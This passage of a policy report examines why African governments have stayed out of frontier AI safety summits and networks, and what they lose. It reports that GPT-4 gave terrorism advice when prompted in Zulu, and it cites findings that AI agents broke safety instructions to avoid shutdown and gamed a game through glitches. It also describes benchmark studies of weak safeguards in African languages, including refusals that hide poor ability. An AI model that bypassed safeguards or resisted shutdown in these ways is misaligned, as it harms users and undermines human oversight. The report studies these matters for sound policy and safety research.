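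- **Digital threats**, such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse.
- **Threats to politics and society**, mainly convincing fakes that weaken trust in government.
- **Physical threats**, as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

The Union took this list from an annex to the UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI. So the work around Bletchley influenced African policy, even though the Commission is not on any list from that summit. However, the section doesn't mention biological weapons or models that evade human control, two of the dangers that ministers described at Seoul two months before the Union adopted the strategy.

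In the document's most original passage, the African Union warns that complex AI could escalate conflicts. For example, if two hostile states use AI to predict each other's behaviour, one system might wrongly forecast an attack. That state would put its forces on alert, the other side's system would treat the alert as a threat, and each response would make the next forecast worse. The Union adds that African countries have had little part in international talks on the subject.

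The strategy also proposes that the Union continuously assess the safety risks of AI, set up an expert group on peace and security, designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and hold a yearly conference on the same subject. Member states would write rules for "advanced and complex AI systems". These proposals do not include a plan for testing frontier models, but a centre that analysed risks to elections and power grids would do some of the work of a safety institute.

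The first phase of the strategy runs from 2025 to 2026, with a review due in 2027, as Capital FM also reported in October 2026. The expert group exists, but the other proposals have made less progress. In August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* still recommended a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that the proposed conference had not begun. In February 2026 the Assembly decided to hold a yearly "AI for Africa Conference", after a first one in Cape Town, but this conference came out of South Africa's work in the G20 group of large economies and has no stated focus on safety.

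### The common position that governments are waiting for

The African Union Peace and Security Council has pushed hardest for a common position on AI. It held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, three weeks after the Seoul summit. Its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024) records that it asked the Commission for a study of AI's effects on the continent, an advisory group, and a Common African Position on AI and its impact on peace, security, democracy and development. It also wanted a separate position on how the laws of war apply to AI.

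The Council asked the Commission to work "expeditiously", with the United Nations' Summit of the Future that September in mind. The Council had reason to think this was possible, because in January 2024 it had adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

The work on AI has gone much more slowly. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Amani Africa, an Addis Ababa think tank that follows the Council, ministers on the Council again called for a common position in March 2025, along with an African charter on AI and a centre to monitor AI developments worldwide. The Commission set up the advisory group the same month, nine months after the first request. Samson Itodo of the civic organisation Yiaga Africa chairs the group, which has a renewable four-year term and must report every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group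 on AI*. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 and discussed plans that included the common position.

On 16 April 2026 the ministers asked the Commission to speed up work on both the study and the common position. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* notes progress only on a shorter policy brief. By then the common position was already too late for the UN summit for which the Council first wanted it, and for the summits in Paris and New Delhi.

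At the April session, ministers named cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the use of AI as a weapon as their main worries. They also supported "meaningful human control", a principle that comes mostly from debates about autonomous weapons. Their worry about cybercrime overlaps with the frontier agenda, since cyberattacks are a central concern of the safety institutes. But the ministers did not discuss testing models before release or setting thresholds for severe risk.

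They did support the "disclosure of source code", which would give African governments more access than any member of the Network has by right. It was among the industrial policies they wanted to promote, and its stated purpose was to help African countries catch up, not to check that models are safe. It is hard to see why American developers would agree.

Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the Council's attitude to AI had changed by the April session. In their view, the Council was rather enthusiastic in 2024 about what AI could do for peace and development, and now paid more attention to who controls the technology and what could go wrong. The later communiqué partly supports their view, since it puts much more weight on sovereignty. But the Council was already concerned about risks in 2024, when it asked for rules on military AI and for work on false information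 generated by AI.

Dersso and Habu also say the Council should next take up autonomous weapons, the energy and water that data centres use, job losses, and surveillance. These are serious problems, and some are urgent in countries where armed groups already use drones. But even critics who want the Council to be more alert to risk don't ask it to take up the evaluation of frontier models.

Neither communiqué mentions the AI summits or the Network. The Council met two months after the New Delhi summit but referred instead to African meetings in Addis Ababa and Algiers and to the need for African influence in "multilateral platforms". In 2024 it had likewise looked to the United Nations and called for a global compact on AI.

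### Coordination through Geneva and the United Nations

The Commission became more active in the second half of 2026, mostly around UN bodies. On 7 September it brought African ambassadors together in Geneva to coordinate their positions in international negotiations on digital technology and AI, according to the opinion article *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*. It also signed an agreement with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency. The strategy recommends this kind of preparation, and the location could be useful because the next AI summit will also be in Geneva.

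The Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy also has a seat on the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, a 40-member body launched in July. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, notes that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs it and that the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo are members, which gives Africa the largest group of policymakers on it. She sees a chance for them to agree on shared priorities. But the commission's task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, so a strong African presence there doesn't make up for the Union's absence from the Network.

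African leaders have also argued at the United Nations for a larger role. The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* quotes President João Lourenço of Angola telling the General Assembly in September that "the voice of Africans must be heard" on AI governance, among other subjects.

The Commission also works directly with the European Union, which could be a useful route into the Network, but so far their cooperation seems to be about other things. The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability* reports that officials at a joint online event on 26 October discussed AI in scientific research, with priorities such as shared data, computing power and training. The African Union's representative spoke about public health, industry, food security and the environment.

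### The Kigali declaration

African governments have shown they can sign a text on AI almost unanimously. At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 4 April 2025, 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa backed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence.

AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text, lists all the signatories and credits the summit's organiser as its source. The NUS Centre for International Law's *CIL Newsletter April 2025* (2025) gives the same total of 52 countries and two organisations. Every African Union member is on the list except the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

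The declaration came from outside the Union's own procedures. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its ICT ministry hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) adds that the Kenyan company Qhala, Smart Africa and the Rwandan centre helped bring the countries together, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. The centre's head, Crystal Rugege, unveiled the text, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. Ministers and officials signed it, so it has broad political support, but it isn't the Common African Position that the Peace and Security Council has been asking for.

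Most of the declaration is about skills, data, computing power, markets and investment. The signatories said that safeguards must prevent harm and protect privacy, and that a planned $60 billion Africa AI Fund should help create a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy. They also endorsed an African scientific panel that would promote research on AI's risks and opportunities. The declaration does not use the word "safety" and contains no commitments on frontier models, severe risks or testing.

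In the document's preamble, the signatories "have regard" to the outcomes of the earlier summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Forty-five of the 52 states had signed nothing at any of those meetings. The phrase commits them to very little, but an African diplomat who wanted a wider role in the summits could cite it as evidence that nearly the whole continent had acknowledged those meetings.

### The Africa AI Council

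The Kigali signatories placed the Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's Steering Committee, which the African Union Commission and the ITU co-chair. The Commission therefore has some say over a council it did not create.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reported a month after the summit that the Council had not yet published an agenda. Rwanda's centre, Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, were helping to develop the Council's strategy and provide its secretariat. Smart Africa's head, Lacina Koné, described the Council's purpose as helping the continent use AI to transform its economies. Wiaterek and colleagues expected the Council to avoid positions that rely heavily on regulation.

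They wanted the Council to take up safety all the same, starting with a working group of African experts that would agree on a regional view of AI risks and represent the Council at international meetings. They had the Network particularly in mind, and argued that Africa was missing information about risks that others wouldn't volunteer. (They described Africa as excluded from the Network's discussions, which overlooks Kenya.)

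This proposal could cause some confusion about who represents the continent. The African Union's strategy gives the Commission the lead in global debates on AI, while Wiaterek and colleagues would give a similar role on safety to experts under a council that answers to Smart Africa. Dersso and Habu already see a risk of fragmented policy within the Union, where the infrastructure department drafted the strategy and the Peace and Security Council asked for the common position. In February 2026 the Assembly also named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for AI. A summit host looking for one person to speak for Africa would have several plausible candidates, but none of them has an agreed position on frontier risks.

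## Why have African states not engaged collectively on frontier risks?

There are five plausible explanations, and none fits the whole record. Hosts invited few African governments to the summits that dealt with frontier risks. The agenda may have had little to do with the harms Africans usually face. Most African governments lack the staff and computing power for the work, and most put economic growth first. Many may also prefer to discuss AI at the United Nations, where they all have a seat.

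Few African states have signed the summit texts, and African states have no joint position on frontier risks. Some explanations account for only one of these facts. For example, the lack of an invitation could explain why a government missed the Bletchley Park summit, but not why the African Union's 55 member states haven't agreed on a position of their own.

### Invitations

The UK invited only three African governments to Bletchley Park, and none of them took part in the second day's testing session. The participants described that session as bringing together governments and the AI developers in their countries, but most of the participating countries had no developer of their own present. The lack of a leading AI company therefore can't explain why African governments were left out, and close ties with Washington and London seem to have mattered more.

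At least one government complained about this sort of imbalance at the time. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, who told the summit that developing countries needed more "representation and voice" in AI governance. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable there, argued that every country should have something like a safety institute and that these institutes should work together in a network. The Network that followed a year later had ten members. (China likes to present itself as the advocate of developing countries, and neither man was speaking for an African government.)

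Invitations explain less about African participation in the later summits. Only twelve African states signed the New Delhi text, although signing would have imposed no burden on them. Without India's invitation list, however, it is impossible to tell how many of the others were invited.

Summit invitations also can't explain the lack of a joint African position. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the Bletchley Declaration and could have taken its concerns to the African Union, regardless of whether the UK had invited the other members.

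### Model risk and deployment risk

One explanation is that the summits and safety institutes have focused on the wrong problem, at least from an African point of view. Orembo makes this case most fully. She accepts that deception, weapons and loss of control are legitimate worries, but argues that safety institutes measure these model risks and largely miss deployment risks, which are already depriving people of loans, welfare payments and correct medical advice. She calls this harm "slow violence" because it builds up gradually and seldom looks like an emergency.

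Her more original point is that common safety measures, such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments, rely on other institutions to act on the information disclosed. For example, a lender might publish a report admitting that its AI system often rejects people without payslips. Somebody will probably use the report to force a change if the country has a strong data protection authority, working courts and a confident press, but otherwise the lender can carry on as before. Orembo adds that safety frameworks also assume reliable electricity and formal employment records.

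She finds support in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the United Nations. The experts found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of structural vulnerabilities, limited infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. They also warned that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources.

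They presented the report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and open to every member state. According to Orembo, the safety session was about making national rules compatible, which left little room to ask what "safety" should cover. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates evidence about its risks.

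African researchers sometimes use frontier safety terms differently. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Samuel Segun and co-authors, has a section on militarisation, abuse and "loss of control". It covers armed drones, extremists who might hijack military AI, private military contractors and terrorist propaganda. People who test frontier models usually use "loss of control" to mean a model evading human oversight.

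One weakness of the framing explanation is that model risk and deployment risk overlap. Wiaterek and colleagues report that attempts to get round a model's safeguards are more likely to succeed in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example illustrates the overlap because it involves both a dangerous capability and an African language. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the effects of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa.

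Cyberattacks are another example. Segun et al. warn that AI programming tools can find weaknesses in poorly secured government websites. They also cite a report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That number probably includes many harmless automated probes, but a Kenyan official would still have little reason to see AI-assisted hacking as a problem only for other countries.

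Orembo argues that the safety agenda serves Africans badly, but she doesn't claim that its framing kept governments away. She may well be right about the agenda even if African ministries had quite different reasons for not taking part.

### What the 26.8 per cent figure measures

Segun and his co-authors found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 per cent). This share is a rough measure of capacity.

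The data come from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2024, which covers 19 topics in 138 countries. Several of the paper's authors also worked on the index. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on the topic "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and initiatives by organisations outside government. A country counted as active if they found at least one kind. They found none in 30 of the 41 African countries, and only Kenya had all three.

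This standard is easy to meet. The evidence for Kenya includes a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI plan to ensure that systems are safe and secure. A country could also count through the work of a university or campaign group, even if its government had done nothing. The share of African governments able to test an advanced model is therefore much lower than 26.8 per cent.

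In other ways the figure may be too low. The sample leaves out 13 of Africa's 54 UN members. The true share was 20 per cent if none of them was active and 44 per cent if all of them were. The index is also getting old. Zimbabwe, for example, launched a national AI strategy in March 2026, according to its ICT minister.

Computing power is scarcer still. Capital FM cites estimates that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45 per cent of that capacity. Segun and his co-authors argue that this shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models, which are a core part of a safety institute's work.

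Better-prepared governments may have been more likely to sign summit texts. Capital FM reports that six African countries had a standalone national strategy when the African Union adopted its AI strategy in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Four of the six have signed at least one summit text, compared with 11 of the other 48 African UN members. But six countries are too few to prove much. Kenya and Nigeria, which had no strategy at the time, had already signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, while Algeria and Benin have signed nothing.

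Limited capacity is a good explanation for why so few African states could contribute to the Network's tests, but it doesn't explain well why they didn't sign a declaration, which requires only a minister's signature. Agreeing on a joint position takes more work, because somebody has to understand the subject well enough to draft it. Still, the African Union found experts to write a 63-page continental strategy, and Kenya joined the Network without a safety institute.

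### Growth, computing power and skills

African governments may understand frontier risks well but have more pressing things to do. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI safety and security were "background issues" for many African countries, far behind the use of AI for economic growth. Capital FM similarly observed in October 2026 that the frameworks governments were drafting focused largely on growth, investment and competitiveness.

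Only 36 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, according to figures from the UN's telecommunication agency cited by Munga. A minister who has to choose will usually put connecting schools to the internet ahead of studying whether a chatbot can deceive its testers.

Many governments also worry more about who owns the technology than about what it might do by itself. Segun and his co-authors argue that Africa's colonial history gives it good reason to focus on sovereignty. They point to Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and to a $1 billion digital programme that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Kenya in 2024. They also cite a 2020 report that accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters through its cameras, an accusation the Chinese government denied.

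The speeches at the Global Dialogue show what governments ask for when they have a few minutes to speak. Ministers from eleven African states spoke in the government plenary on the afternoon of 7 July. The table summarises their requests, based on the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The UN produced the transcript with speech recognition software and does not treat it as an official record. The last column shows whether each country had signed a text at any of the four AI summits.

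| State | What the minister asked for or proposed | Summit signatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Chad | Support suited to each country's means; common rules for Central Africa on data and cybersecurity | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Shared benefits; international efforts to protect citizens from ideological influence through AI | No |
| Malawi | Investment in energy, computing power and skills | No |
| Mali | Clear international rules, national control of data, and African languages in AI | No |
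| Mozambique | A voice for developing countries in global rules; investment in skills and infrastructure | Yes |
| Namibia | Regional AI hubs, open data, and open-source models that do not compromise safety | No |
| Rwanda | Infrastructure, skills and finance; more uniform rules across African markets | Yes |
| Senegal | Support for an international network on AI capacity | Yes |
| Somalia | International cooperation, since no country or regional bloc can govern AI alone | No |
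| Uganda | Computing power, skills and finance; compatible standards for safe AI | No |
| Zimbabwe | A global fund for AI capacity; mutual recognition of ethics standards | No |

Nearly all of this concerns development, infrastructure or a fair share in making the rules. Some ministers did talk about dangers. Mali's minister called AI a "systemic risk", by which he mainly meant foreign control of data and biased systems, and Namibia's described AI-assisted violence against women. None of the eleven talked about biological weapons, testing models before release or AI that escapes human control.

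Malawi's minister came closest to explaining how safety and development can conflict. He said that other countries expect as much of Malawi as of larger economies, so it must either "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind".

The speeches are weaker evidence than they look, though. The plenary's official theme was "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", so ministers who talked about benefits were keeping to the subject, and speakers had very little time. Even so, Germany's digital minister used the same session to announce a national institute for evaluating advanced AI systems.

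Governments outside Africa share the preference for development. Before the Dialogue, organisations and individuals around the world made more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking covers governments from every region. In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her country's view as "capacity before compliance", which is close to the position of several African ministers.

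Governments can also pursue both growth and safety. Singapore is keen to make money from AI, and it also leads some of the Network's testing. Priorities become a constraint when the same three or four officials have to do everything, but it is then hard to tell whether the problem is priorities or a lack of capacity.

### The United Nations as the preferred forum

African governments may have engaged less with the summits because they preferred the UN, where they don't need a host's invitation and their 54 votes make them difficult to ignore. Zimbabwe's minister told the Dialogue that for the first time every nation had "an equal seat at the table". Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, likewise presented the meeting as a step towards giving everyone an equal voice, although Rwanda had been included in the summits since Bletchley.

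The turnout supports this explanation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. African governments gave 11 of the 27 statements by governments and the European Union in the plenary on 7 July, and eight of those 11 came from states that had never signed a summit text. This count covers one afternoon, and other governments had spoken the day before, so the African share of statements across the whole Dialogue may have been quite different.

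Africans also had some influence over the programme. Senegal's digital minister co-chaired the session on AI divides, according to Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026), and argued that developing countries should help design AI tools as well as use them. Uganda's minister said his country aligned itself with a statement delivered on behalf of the African Group, through which African states coordinate at the UN. African states therefore did speak collectively about AI in Geneva, though it is unclear from his remark whether the group mentioned frontier risks.

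#### The African members of the Scientific Panel

Africans hold a larger share of the seats on the UN's Scientific Panel on AI than they have had of the signatures at any summit. Eight of the panel's 40 members (20 per cent) come from African countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the countries as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. The Ethiopian member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory for sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*.

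Kenya and Rwanda, the only African states to have signed at all four summits, have nobody on the panel. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda each have a member but have never signed a summit text. But members serve in a personal capacity, so their governments can't instruct them, and the eight African members are not a delegation.

The General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No African state opposed the appointments. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes most of Africa, regretted that the appointments had been put to a vote.

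#### Did Kenya lead the talks on the Global Digital Compact?

The panel and the Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in 2024. The Standard reported in January 2026 that Kenya had co-facilitated the negotiations with Sweden. Co-facilitators are the ambassadors who steer the talks and seek wording everyone can accept, so the role would have been considerable.

The newspaper's account conflicts with UN records. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page shows that the first co-facilitators, appointed in October 2022, were the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden. A year later, the General Assembly's president gave the role to Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia in a letter (United Nations, 2023). They still held it in September 2024, according to the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes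 in the 79th session*.

The Standard also credits Kenya with helping to establish the panel and the Dialogue. Kenya may have helped, as many countries did, but Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* names Costa Rica and Spain as leaders of the talks that set them up. Kenya's documented role was in a different project, an international network on AI capacity. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network, told the Dialogue that Kenya and Saudi Arabia had initiated it.

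The correct record supports the forum explanation more strongly than the newspaper's version does. Rwanda and then Zambia helped lead the talks on the Compact, and Namibia and Germany led those on the wider Pact for the Future. These three African states had leading roles in UN negotiations at a time when no African state took part in a leaders' session at the AI summits.

#### What the forum explanation leaves out

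A government can take part in both the UN and the summits by sending one minister to Geneva and another to New Delhi. Rwanda and Senegal have been active in both. Doing both may be harder for a small ministry. Munga points out that four UN bodies or conferences with overlapping agendas on AI met in Geneva that July, which would keep most digital ministries busy even without the summits.

The timing doesn't fit well either. The General Assembly decided only in August 2025 to hold the Dialogue, so African governments couldn't have preferred it to the earlier summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. They could have been waiting for the UN more generally, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council did look to the UN in 2024, but that is harder to prove.

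The UN has also given African states little basis for acting together on frontier risks. The Dialogue ended with a summary by its two chairs, so no government had to sign anything. Although governments had equal seats, the plenary ran out of time before all of them could speak, and the organisers apologised to those still waiting. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" by the UN. Its representative in Geneva said voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work.

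### The explanations against the record

The number of African signatories rose as the summits moved from safety to development, but their share of all signatories barely changed, from 11 per cent at Bletchley to 13 per cent in New Delhi. This suggests that neither the summits' focus on safety nor African states' other priorities is enough to explain why more of them have not signed. If either were the main obstacle, the share should have risen more in New Delhi. That summit was about access, skills and computing power, which African ministers asked for in Geneva five months later.

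The Kigali declaration of April 2025 lists 52 African states (Ingabire gave the number as 49 in Geneva), which shows that African states can act together. Yet 41 of the listed states did not sign the New Delhi text ten months later, although both texts are mainly about development.

Since the subject was similar, the difference probably has more to do with who asked. Rwanda hosted the Kigali summit, and the signatories could regard the text as their own. This fits the invitation and forum explanations better than the other three. A more mundane possibility is that the organisers in Kigali spent months collecting African signatures and Indian officials did not.

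No outsider controlled the agenda in Kigali, yet the text African governments wrote there made no commitments on frontier models or severe risks. They could have added a sentence about biological weapons without a testing laboratory or an invitation from Britain. Their priorities best explain the omission, though framing may have contributed. Limited capacity may also have played a part if few of the drafters worked on frontier safety.

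The most likely explanation is a combination of causes that changed over time. In 2023 and 2024, most African governments were absent from the meetings where others discussed frontier risks. By the time the summits grew larger, their official texts had shifted their focus to development, as had Africa's own joint efforts. The African Union Commission had a mandate to coordinate from July 2024 but still had no agreed position to put forward.

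Four summits are limited evidence for this inference. The host, theme, number of participants and US policy all changed between them, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one. The percentages also rest on small numbers, and three more African signatures in New Delhi would have raised the share from 13 to about 16 per cent. Framing could also have done lasting damage that this test wouldn't detect, if governments decided after Bletchley that the summits weren't for them and ignored the later change of theme.

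Signatures are also an indirect measure of interest in frontier risks. No summit has offered a text on frontier risks to every African government, so it is unknown how many would sign one.

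## What do African states lose by staying outside, and what would joining cost?

Most clearly, African states outside the Network lose influence over what it tests and in which languages. Some African researchers also believe that members receive warnings about AI risks that outsiders don't, but they give no example. Joining would probably cost a government little money, but it would require skilled staff that most African governments can't easily spare. It is unclear whether new members can join, because the membership hasn't changed since September 2024.

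### Do members hear about risks that others don't?

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that active participation in international safety discussions is essential for getting risk information that "will not be voluntarily shared otherwise". They say that African countries that stay away miss intelligence that could help protect them, and that engaging with international bodies takes few resources compared with the likely benefit.

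The reasoning is plausible. Suppose the UK's institute found that a new model was very good at breaking into a certain kind of banking software. Publishing the details would help criminals, but the institute could privately warn a few trusted governments. A bank regulator in Accra would want to receive that warning.

Wiaterek and colleagues don't give a case in which this happened. They write of Africa's "exclusion" from the Network and overlook Kenya, which is a member and therefore the obvious test of their argument. If members receive valuable warnings, Kenyan officials should have received some by then.

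The Network's founding documents don't guarantee such warnings. Members planned to share results only where appropriate, so the United States could decline to share a finding with Kenya without breaking any rule. Wiaterek and colleagues' article gives no example of such a warning, but members may still share them confidentially, without any public record.

Even the network's larger members may have less information to pass on than outsiders think. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body, found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

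Some information also reaches African countries without the Network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes a case from Ghana, which is not a member. OpenAI found that a self-described youth organisation had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election. The company banned the accounts and published the case in February 2025. Anthropic later responded in much the same way to political posts that someone in Kenya had written with Claude. But OpenAI published its findings after Ghanaians had voted, so an earlier, private warning would have been more useful to the electoral authorities.

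Orembo argues that countries outside the Network also lose the chance to test foreign AI systems, which may be safe where they were first used but unsafe elsewhere. But membership doesn't by itself give a country access to unreleased models, because companies grant that access voluntarily.

| Possible benefit | Network members | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Published test reports and guidance | Can help write them | Can read and use them |
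| Languages and tasks in joint tests | Can propose them, as Kenya did | Depend on the members' choices |
| Identity of the models behind anonymised results | May know it, if they judged the answers | Can't learn it from the reports |
| Access to unreleased models | Need the developer's agreement | Need the developer's agreement |
| Confidential warnings about risks | Possible, but not guaranteed | Depend on goodwill |

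Kenya's membership has made the most visible difference in the second row, through its fraud tasks and its checks on the AI judges' Kiswahili verdicts. No other African government is a member, so none can argue within the network for including Hausa, Amharic or Wolof.

### Why frontier AI concerns countries that don't build it

A broader case for engagement doesn't depend on confidential warnings. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries need to influence advanced AI while companies are still developing it. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

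The paper starts from weaknesses that many countries in the Global South share, such as fragile institutions, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour. It then describes six ways highly capable AI could make matters worse.

The first is economic. Companies in rich countries send work such as telemarketing and IT support abroad because wages are lower there. If AI can do this work more cheaply, they may automate it at home instead. Robots could later have the same effect on manual work. Poorer countries would lose export income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that build AI and have the infrastructure to use it.

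War could also become more frequent and more destructive. Autonomous weapons spare the lives of an attacker's soldiers, which makes it politically easier to start a war, and they allow small groups to carry out large attacks. AI might also show people with little training how to make biological weapons. African countries could suffer from this technology without building any of it, since foreign powers already supply drones and other weapons to warring sides. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have done so in Sudan.

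Governments might use the same technology against their own citizens. AI agents could watch opponents around the clock and block criticism at little cost, and they would be less likely than soldiers to disobey an order out of conscience. Many countries lack the independent courts, data protection and well-funded civil society groups that could stop this.

Manipulation is a related worry. A system that knows a user's personal details and talks like a friend could win that person's trust and then exploit it. Abungu and colleagues think people in the Global South are more exposed because they trust AI more, according to surveys, and have had less schooling on average. The survey evidence for Africa is fairly limited. Of the four countries that one study singled out for high trust, only South Africa is on the continent.

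Abungu and colleagues also expect Western culture to become more dominant. Developers train models largely on internet text, which overrepresents some parts of the world, and then adjust them using people's judgments of good and bad answers. If schools, businesses and ministries everywhere adopt these models, they will adopt some of those judgments too. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would do much to change this.

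The last danger is mass death, possibly human extinction. Developers can't yet specify exactly what they want a system to do, and the people who rate its answers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A very capable system might therefore learn the wrong goal and resist being shut down or seek more resources because doing so helps it reach that goal.

In 2024, Abungu and colleagues cited small-scale signs of this, such as a system that won a game by exploiting glitches. By July 2026, the UN's Scientific Panel had found growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions. It reported that some had broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down.

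#### Why national rules may not be enough

Abungu and colleagues don't think governments can deal with these risks through domestic rules alone. People reach AI models over the internet, so if a country blocks a dangerous model, its citizens may still reach it through virtual private networks. Even China's firewall isn't fully effective. A government could try to slow a model down at the data centres that run it, but it may not know which ones to target, and they may be abroad. Regulators also lack money and expertise. When Abungu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society.

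This argument is a little overstated. A ban that some people evade can still protect most of the others, and a government can regulate how its own hospitals, banks and police use AI without blocking anything. But such rules can't change how a company in California trains its next model.

They therefore recommend that governments appoint study groups on highly capable AI, cover its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. Joining the Network isn't one of their recommendations, although a coalition could pursue it.

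Membership would also help with only some of the six dangers. The Network's members study how to measure what models can do, which is relevant to cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They can't stop a company from moving call-centre jobs back to Europe, and a government that joins may itself be using AI to repress its citizens. The paper gives African governments a good reason to take frontier AI seriously, but a weaker reason to join the Network.

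### How well do safeguards work in African languages?

Outsiders' dependence on other people's tests is easiest to see in language. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' behaviour in ten African languages and in English. An AI model wrote realistic scenarios for the countries where people speak each language. For each scenario, it then wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones, so that only the intent changed. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. The final set has about 2,000 requests per language.

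Another AI model then scored a selection of models from 0 to 100 on how safely they handled the requests and how well they wrote. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
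| Qwen3.5 4B | 36 | 78 | 16 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

The best commercial model was nearly as safe in African languages as in English, so the gap isn't inevitable. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna, which comes from the same company, though Azime and colleagues also had people check a sample. The gap was much wider for the last three models, which anyone can download.

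The UN's Scientific Panel points out that downloadable models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that the producer can't cut off access. An African clinic with little money might choose one for those reasons. Yet in these tests, the models that gave users the most control had the weakest safeguards in African languages.

Developers often add a separate filter that screens requests before the main model answers them. Nearly half of the filters Azime and colleagues tested scored about 53 per cent or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages. Guessing would score around 50 per cent on an evenly divided set.

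#### When a refusal isn't a sign of safety

Poor language skills can make a model look safer than it is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, and it refused them all. But 96 per cent of the refusals were low-quality, and the model was unhelpful on about three-quarters of harmless requests. It often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all. A model that can barely write Hausa can't write dangerous instructions in it, but this protection may disappear when its Hausa improves.

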